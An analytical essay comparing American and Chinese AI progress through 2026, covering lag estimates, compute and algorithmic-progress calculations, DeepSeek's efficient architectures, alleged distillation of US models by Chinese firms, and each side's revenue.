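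Faster progress also means that Chinese models can be fewer months behind without being any closer in capability. Suppose that time horizons double every eight months and Chinese models are eight months behind. They can then do tasks half as long as the leading US models can. If the doubling time and the lag both fall to four months, they can still only do tasks half as long. thezvi probably meant this when writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

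### Models that the developers haven't released

These estimates all compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released.

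Chinese developers must also have some unreleased models, since every model exists for a while before its launch. It is much harder to know whether any of them is far ahead of the public ones. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety checks, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model. These delays are short, but they are weak evidence about what else exists because the companies had already announced both models. Chinese developers have less computing power, which makes it harder to train a much larger model and keep it for internal use. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the private lead is smaller in China.

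Unreleased models change the lag only if their lead over public models differs between the two countries. If the best unreleased American model were three months ahead of the best public one, and the best unreleased Chinese model were one month ahead, the true lag would be two months longer than the public lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from three months to five, and the ratio of task lengths would rise from 1.8 to 2.6. Only the public lag matters to a business choosing a model today, but the lag between unreleased models matters more for AI research, because a company can use its strongest model to help build the next one without selling access to it.

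## Working out how large a lead extra computing power should buy

If developers in both countries know the same methods, seven times the computing power should put American models about seven months ahead. That matches the average lag Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025. Even 23 times the computing power, which is more than any estimate of the US advantage, would probably give them a lead of only one to two years.

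A huge advantage in money buys only a modest lead because little of the money pays for training, and training has steeply diminishing returns.

### How much of the money reaches a training run

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $23.1 billion on compute in 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Stanford HAI used. About $10.7 billion went to inference and $12.4 billion to research and development (R&D). The R&D spending equals only about 4% of American private AI investment that year.

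The figures for Anthropic are rough. Epoch AI counted all $4.1 billion of Anthropic's reported spending on model training as R&D compute. It estimated inference spending at $2.7 billion, based on projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%.

Less than half of R&D compute goes to the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also use compute to test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

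| Company and period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The shares are also of spending, not computing operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations.

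The OpenAI estimate depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. The R&D total is also uncertain. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the $1 billion, which is why its total is $5 billion and Stanford HAI's is $4 billion.

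If a tenth of R&D compute also went to final runs in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on them, less than half a percent of the $285.9 billion that investors put into American AI companies. The American total is higher because Google, Meta and others also trained models, but the 23-to-1 investment ratio is still a poor guide to the size of each side's training runs.

### Diminishing returns from training compute

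In the first phase of training, a model's prediction error, or *loss*, is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that loss falls as compute grows, following a power law:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which reduces it by about 11%. Reducing it by another 11% requires another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss requires 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

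Seven times the compute cuts the error by 9%, and 23 times the compute cuts it by 15%. The scaling law behind these figures applies when the developer picks a sensible model size and amount of data for the available compute and otherwise keeps the same methods.

An 11% cut in the loss can still matter a great deal, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most are easy even for a weak model, such as the end of a common phrase. Much of the remaining error is on harder tokens, such as the result of a calculation or the line of code that fixes a bug, which often decide whether a model can do a task. Small improvements also add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will succeed 61% of the time.

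For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and its GPT-4o about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The difference is only 3%, but GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher on Anthropic's capability index, 137 to 127. On Epoch AI's similar index, the best American and Chinese models were nine points apart in late 2025.

The same figures show the limits of the power law. OpenAI's o1 has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 142.5, well above GPT-4.5. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later phase of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on this phase. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that at the same loss, open-weight reasoning models still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models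 overall. A developer with less compute for the first phase can therefore make up some of the difference through reinforcement learning, though that needs compute too.

### Converting a compute advantage into months

Each year, better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. This is *algorithmic progress*, and it gives a way to convert a compute advantage into time. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model in a year without buying any more chips. In general,

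months = 12 × log(compute advantage) / log(yearly reduction)

For a fivefold advantage and a sixfold reduction, this is 12 × 0.699/0.778, or about 11 months. A tenfold advantage is worth about 15.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models on a single scale of ability using results from 38 tests. They first looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models had different amounts of compute but the same training methods, so the researchers could measure the effect of compute alone:

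ability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + b

The term b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. However, the three Llama generations gave quite different results, and the full range runs from no progress to a 50-fold reduction a year in the compute needed for the same performance.

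Other estimates vary just as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists two studies with a central estimate of threefold a year and one with 16-fold. Its author's guess is tenfold. At the threefold rate, five times the compute is worth 18 months and ten times is worth 25 months. One study based on small experiments implies only 2.23-fold a year, which would make a tenfold advantage worth almost three years.

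These conversions all assume that the developer with less compute never gets more. That was wrong for 2023 to 2025, when both countries were adding chips quickly, so Chinese developers could reach an earlier American level through a combination of better methods and larger training runs.

A better calculation for those years uses the total rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, nearly twice the 0.297 from methods and data. By their formula, seven times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(7), or 0.33 units. At 0.55 units a year, the side with less compute would make up that gap in about seven months, provided that both sides' compute grows at the same rate.

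| Compute advantage | Lead in months, fixed compute, threefold algorithmic progress a year | The same, sixfold | The same, tenfold | Lead in months, both sides' compute growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 18 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 times | 21 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 23 times | 34 | 21 | 16 | 11 |

The last column is the most useful for the models in the AI Index, and it doesn't need a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, the least certain number here. It does depend on the 0.168 figure, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama generations. For a sevenfold advantage, that range gives a lead of 5 to 8.5 months.

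### What the conversion assumes

The most important assumption is that developers in both countries know the same methods at the same time. If Chinese developers learned of every improvement three months late, the leads in the fixed-compute columns would grow by three months and those in the last column by about a month and a half. If they had better methods than the Americans, the leads would shrink.

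This assumption is false even within the US. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The estimates of algorithmic progress often make the same assumption. Epoch AI's essay mentions a criticism that, as a result, one of the threefold estimates could be up to nine times too fast.

The conversion also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. But in one experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. When savings grow with scale in this way, the developer with more compute gains more from the same discovery, and the table understates its lead.

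Finally, the calculation depends on the ratio of American to Chinese training compute, which nobody outside the companies knows. The sevenfold figure covers chips for all uses, not just training. Stanford HAI reports that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but adds that this is hard to confirm for recent years because American developers don't publish their figures.

### Comparing the expected lead with the measured one

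Epoch AI's measured average of seven months almost exactly matches the last column's figure for a sevenfold advantage. CAISI's 2026 estimates of six and eight months are also close. The agreement is partly luck, since both the measured and calculated leads are uncertain, but it resolves most of the puzzle for the period up to early 2026, because American models were about as far ahead as their computing power should have put them.

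The gap in ability can be checked without using months. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points above it on Epoch AI's index, which uses the same method, so one unit equals about 24 points. Seven times the compute should therefore give a lead of about eight points. The measured lead was eight or nine points from late 2025 into 2026.

The small gap on Arena is also less surprising. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's expected win rate against ByteDance's model. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's mini models may be several times smaller than the full versions. So even within one company, a model several times larger can win only slightly more than half the votes. However, OpenAI probably trained the small model partly on the large one's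 outputs, which would make it better than its size suggests.

Some Chinese developers did better than the calculation predicts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's o1 about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. In the table, a tenfold advantage corresponds to a lead of eight months when both sides' compute is growing, or 15 months when compute is fixed and the sixfold rate applies. Raschka measured R1's lag at 130 days, or just over four months.

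Z.ai is a more extreme case. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai reported for the year to June 2025, which would suggest a lead of about a year or more, but CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind. The true ratio for GLM-5.2 may have been smaller, because the model came out a year after the period in Z.ai's accounts and the accounts leave out some of the company's own hardware. The ratio would have to be about five for a six-month lag to match the last column.

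The gap at the end of 2026 is also smaller than expected. The lag is shorter partly because the leading models improved faster, but by September their lead over open-weight models had also fallen to five points, which is what 3.5 times the compute should produce.

### Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Most developers keep such information secret. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models "used considerably less". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

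The size of such a run follows from Denain and Wu's method:

chip-hours = operations / (operations per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600)

An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If it achieves a quarter of that speed on average, 10^26 operations take about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $225 million. Denain and Wu's full ranges for speed and price give a cost of $120 million to $560 million.

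A run of this size would cost Anthropic about 2% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was nearly $10 billion according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chinese developers could also carry out such a run. In theory, Huawei's data center in Horinger, which has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could finish it in about two months, though Huawei's chips would probably take longer in practice.

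This makes it less likely that a shortage of chips for the final run kept Chinese models behind. It may even apply to the model in the 2.7% comparison. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 each used under 10^26 operations, which would include Opus 4.6, and thought that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more.

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Ho and colleagues' earlier data give it a smaller majority, 54% (0.297 of 0.55 units a year). *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80%. If Kaplan is right, American developers got less of their progress from larger training runs than outsiders assumed, and Chinese developers with good methods could get most of the same gains.

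### Why better methods also take compute

Compute still matters. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find the better methods. Many ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, so a developer can't be sure of them without expensive tests. Those tests are part of the 80% to 90% of R&D compute that doesn't go to final runs.

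Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a great deal of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can fully make up the difference through efficiency.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two inputs combine:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

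With equally productive researchers and seven times the R&D compute, American developers would make progress 7^0.45, or 2.4, times as fast as Chinese developers. If American methods improved sixfold a year, those of Chinese developers working entirely alone would improve about 2.1-fold. After one year, the Americans' better methods would make their sevenfold compute advantage equivalent to a 20-fold one. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead would grow from about eight points to 12 after one year and 16 after two.

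The exponents come from only one researcher's model, but any model in which experiments need compute predicts that the gap between two countries with unequal compute will widen if they learn nothing from each other. The measured gap has narrowed instead. Chinese developers must therefore have obtained many improvements without running all the experiments behind them, or have been much better than American developers at finding their own.

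## Explaining how Chinese developers came close on less money

By September 2026, the American lead over the best open-weight models had shrunk to the size expected from having 3.5 times as much computing power, although the US still had about seven times as much. Computing power therefore leaves a roughly twofold difference in efficiency unexplained. It also does not explain why the gap did not widen from 2023 to 2025.

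The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers learned a lot from other people's results, including one another's. Training on the outputs of American models may have gained them a few more months of progress. DeepSeek's efficient designs have received the most attention, but American developers can use them too.

### Efficient design

A standard language model uses all its parameters for every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

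Developers estimate the computing needed for the first phase of training with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, used all 405 billion of its parameters for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than 11 times as many. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama on most tasks.

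But this advantage over Llama did not extend to American developers in general. Google researchers had used mixture-of-experts in language models by 2017, and Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's open-weight models also use it.

All the experts have to fit in the chips' memory, even the idle ones, so DeepSeek also uses low-precision arithmetic. Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and which Nvidia's chips can process about twice as fast. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Most of its parameters take up only 4 bits each. At 16 bits, 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 40 H100s, and at 4 bits, ten. On current chips, V4's mix of 4-bit and 8-bit calculations runs no faster than 8-bit calculations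 alone, so for now the 4-bit numbers mostly save memory.

DeepSeek has also reduced the computation and memory needed for *attention*, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones. The chips store a record of every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. V4 merges the records of neighboring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then use only the most relevant records, while others merge many more and use them all. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations for each new token as the earlier V3.2, and 10% as much cache. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* finds that the cache is about 2% the size of a common older design's.

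By September 2026, DeepSeek had reduced the cache to 890 bytes per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). That is 437 times smaller than in the company's first model. A million tokens now take up 0.9 gigabytes instead of 389, which would nearly fill the memory of five H100s.

A smaller cache mainly helps with serving users. That is valuable in China, where high-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to making more AI chips. A smaller cache also lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts.

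V4.1-Flash gives a rough idea of how quickly such improvements add up. In DeepSeek's tests after the first phase of training, it did about as well as V4-Pro with a third of the parameters. It has up to 16 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so by the rule above it took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens, took 9.7 × 10^24. DeepSeek therefore needed less than half the computing to get a similar result about five months later.

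Over a full year, that pace would cut the requirement about sevenfold, close to the sixfold estimate for the whole field. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and DeepSeek attributes the gain to better training data as well as better design. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek was improving at about the same rate as the field, not faster.

A comparison with American models also gives no sign that V4-Pro was much more efficient than they were. The first phase of its training took about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. When both sides' computing power is growing, a tenfold compute advantage should produce a lead of about eight months, and CAISI estimated that V4-Pro was eight months behind. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside the American companies knows exactly how much compute their models used.

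### What DeepSeek's training runs cost

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took this for the full cost of building a leading model. Gul recalls that DeepSeek's sudden fame in early 2025 erased $1 trillion from the value of American technology stocks.

The V3 technical report says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also omits salaries and assumes the chips were rented by the hour, although DeepSeek had its own cluster. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs used 10% to 23% of R&D compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent about $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute for V3.

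R1's reported cost is even easier to misread because it covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put that cost at $294,000 in a Nature paper in September 2025. Training V3 and then turning it into R1 cost about $5.9 million in total.

V3's $5.6 million is the cost of its final training run, so a fair comparison is with another model's final run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million to train on that basis, using the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimated range. That is about 70 times as much, though GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. DeepSeek's costs have probably risen since V3. The first phase of V4-Pro's training would have cost about $22 million if it had used H100s at a quarter of their top speed and $2 per hour each.

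The low figures show that a developer with good methods could train a strong model for millions of dollars, but they don't include the cost of finding those methods.

### Published methods and open weights

A developer that already knows which methods work can skip many failed experiments. It can learn these methods from papers and use other developers' open weights to check the results and examine the design directly.

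*DeepSeek-V4* is a good example of borrowing. DeepSeek trained the model with Muon, a procedure for adjusting the weights that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and researchers at Moonshot later adapted for large models. DeepSeek connected the layers with a version of Hyper-Connections, a design from ByteDance. It found that the original version often made training unstable in deep networks, worked out a mathematical constraint that prevents this, and published it.

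For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek adapted YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University. The upper half of the network reuses information from the lower half, which nearly halves the computation needed to process a long prompt. Other Chinese developers borrow from DeepSeek. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek's V3, and Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5.

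The leading American companies publish much less. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. These companies probably repeat a good deal of one another's work, while Chinese developers can divide it among themselves.

However, American developers can read Chinese papers too. Open publication lowers costs for everyone, so it can't by itself explain why Chinese developers kept up. They gain a relative advantage only from what they learn about the Americans' unpublished work.

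When a secretive company releases a product, rivals still learn that its approach works. OpenAI explained little about how it trained o1, which came out in September 2024, yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months later. Epoch AI also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Researchers also spread what they know when they change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

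Copying has limits, according to Epoch AI. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax also use a large share of their compute for experiments, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that copying can't replace doing their own.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because that share doesn't measure how many more experiments the two companies would have needed without other people's results. By Tadepalli's formula, developers with a seventh of the R&D compute would improve their methods at less than half the American pace if they worked alone. Chinese developers seem to have nearly matched the American pace from 2023 to 2025. Little besides shared knowledge seems able to explain such a large difference year after year.

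### What American companies and officials allege about distillation

*Distillation* originally meant training one model to match the probabilities that another gives to every possible next token. Commercial services don't provide all of those probabilities, and today's looser version uses only the stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models this way. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models against the owners' terms of service.

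Distillation can work very well. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's outputs, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 28.9%. According to Epoch AI, distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, compared with trillions for the first phase of training.

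In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks down the total.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
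| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

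In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

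The agencies' account of DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the original V3 and R1 were out by January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but neither American model was publicly available by mid-2025. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the account's details, though it doesn't show that the allegations are false.

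The Chinese government rejected the allegations. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Neither ministry disputed specific numbers in these statements. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February also stayed silent at first, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

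DeepSeek had said earlier, in material published with its Nature paper, that V3's training data contained web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. It said it had not added such answers deliberately.

The commerce ministry is right that American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines completed the first phase of training its Inkling model independently, then began the later phase with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The difference is that Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this legally.

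### How much distillation can explain

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. Quartz noted this spring that American companies had released no evidence distinguishing distillation from independent development, and the security agencies' September advisory didn't distinguish them either.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. At that rate, Moonshot's and MiniMax's alleged exchanges would total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens combined. Olmo 3's dataset of example answers had 20 billion, so Lambert thinks this amount could meaningfully improve the later phases of training.

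Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be slightly too strong, because on the same assumption they come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, close to the 4 billion that can distill R1 into a smaller model. But DeepSeek spread the exchanges over several purposes, and a company that already has a strong reasoning model gains less from another model's answers than a small Qwen model did.

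Distillation also can't replace a company's own reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model becomes more likely to repeat successful approaches. The attempts must come mainly from the model itself, so another model's answers are of limited use. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mostly give reinforcement learning a good start and that the large gains come afterwards.

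DeepSeek also showed that a model can learn to reason without initial examples. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the model produced by V3's first phase, using reinforcement learning alone. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. But training was less efficient without the examples, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

The Zyphra essay also explains how distillation saves money. American developers pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers can get some of the same material from an American model for much less. If they lost access to American models, they could hire Chinese experts instead, which would at first raise their costs and cause some delay.

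Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed to reach a given level severalfold, though not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, it shortens the lag by about four months when both sides' computing power is growing, so without distillation the average lag would have been about 11 months instead of seven. A sevenfold compute disadvantage alone accounts for only seven of those 11 months, which would mean that Chinese developers' other methods were somewhat worse than American ones.

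Four months is probably too high for the whole period, because the alleged campaigns began in late 2024 and grew later. Lambert doubts that the effect is crucial or easy to measure in months. I would still be surprised if it were zero, given how much effort the companies apparently put into the campaigns.

None of these allegations directly explains the AI Index's 2.7% gap. The best Chinese model in that comparison came from ByteDance, which neither Anthropic nor the security agencies accused.

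### Researchers

Chinese developers needed excellent researchers to use other people's methods so quickly. Stanford HAI's list of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers gives some evidence of how many they have.

| Papers in the top 100 with authors in | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The US had almost twice as many papers on the list as China in 2021, but only 12% more in 2024. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. The list has become a worse guide to work on leading models, though, because companies publish less of that work, and unpublished methods can't be cited. The number of papers from industry on the list fell from 17 to six over the same period.

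Many of the people who built China's models trained in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek therefore drew on some American research experience but did not depend on people returning from the US. Staff at other Chinese companies may have different backgrounds.

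The number of AI researchers moving to the US has fallen 89% since 2017, but this explains much less. The number dropped 80% in the last year alone, from about 55% of its 2017 level, so about half of the fall came too late to have much effect on the models of March 2026. Zeki, the data company behind the figure, also identifies only researchers outside China, so its data can't show how many Chinese researchers decided to stay home.

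Lower pay helps explain how Chinese companies manage on less money. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The same budget can pay for more researchers in China, though the American companies can use their higher salaries to attract the best people from anywhere.

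More researchers can partly make up for less compute. By Tadepalli's formula, Chinese developers would need about five times as many equally productive researchers to offset a sevenfold disadvantage in R&D compute. The publication figures give no evidence that they have that many.

### Competition among many developers

Gul argues that China's strength lies in its number of capable developers, which also include Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and StepFun. China would remain competitive even if one or two of them failed.

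Some of the new entrants are companies known for other products. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose between models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, and the model was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Use on OpenRouter reflects price and popularity more than ability, and Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't access it through OpenRouter. But LongCat at least shows that a new entrant could train a widely used model without Nvidia's chips.

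Having many developers also shortens the measured lag, because only the best Chinese model counts. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance have all led Chinese or open-weight models on some measure since January 2025. If one company releases a major model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. If four equally good companies each release that often and space their releases evenly, the latest model is about three weeks old on average. The true effect is smaller, since the companies aren't equally good and don't release models at regular intervals.

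Competition also splits a limited supply of chips among dozens of companies, each of which could train a larger model if it had the others' share. BOFIT describes how scarce computing power pushed Chinese developers toward efficiency and open weights. Open publication reduces the waste from having so many developers, because they don't all need to repeat the same experiments. I think the combination of competition and open publication is more important than the number of companies alone.

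### Which explanations could put China ahead

Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation mainly help developers with less compute catch up, and that these developers could pass the leaders only through better innovation of their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a stronger claim in September, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

Bessent's conclusion would follow only if Chinese developers did nothing but distill. Lambert points out that a model trained partly on another's outputs can surpass it, and that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, probably thanks to distillation from Opus. A developer can distill from several models, add its own reinforcement learning and beat them all at some task. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives the cybersecurity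 skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. But CAISI found the next version, GLM-5.2, far behind GPT-5.5 at hacking, which suggests that any such advantage was narrow or brief.

| Explanation | Likely contribution to keeping up | Could it put China ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of other developers' methods | Large, and probably the main reason the gap didn't widen | Not alone, because American developers can copy too |
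| Distillation of American models | Perhaps zero to four months | Unlikely, except at particular tasks |
| Efficient design | Large savings, mostly matched by American developers | Yes, if Chinese developers find a major improvement first and keep it secret for long enough |
| Skilled researchers | Necessary for all the others | Yes, through new methods |
| Many competing developers | Modest | It improves the chance that one of them finds such a method |

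The contributions in the table are my judgments, and they can't simply be added up. Good researchers make copying faster, for example, and distillation is more useful to a company with a strong reinforcement learning program.

Open publication makes it harder in one way for Chinese developers to overtake American ones. If DeepSeek found a way to cut training compute tenfold and published it as usual, American developers could within months apply it to their much larger stock of chips. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, which would favor the Americans. To stay ahead, a Chinese developer would probably have to keep its best methods secret, and other Chinese developers would then lose one of the main advantages that brought them this close.

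## Judging what the extra US money has bought and whether China can keep paying

By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about ten times as much revenue as all of China's AI models brought in. That difference is much larger than you would expect from a lag of a few months, and it is the clearest return so far on the extra American money. The two companies don't yet earn enough to cover their spending. Chinese companies spend less but have even less revenue, so they depend heavily on investors and the state.

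### Revenue and the capacity to serve customers

Rhodium Group estimated that China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that pace, Anthropic brings in as much in about 58 days as Rhodium estimates all Chinese models do in a year.

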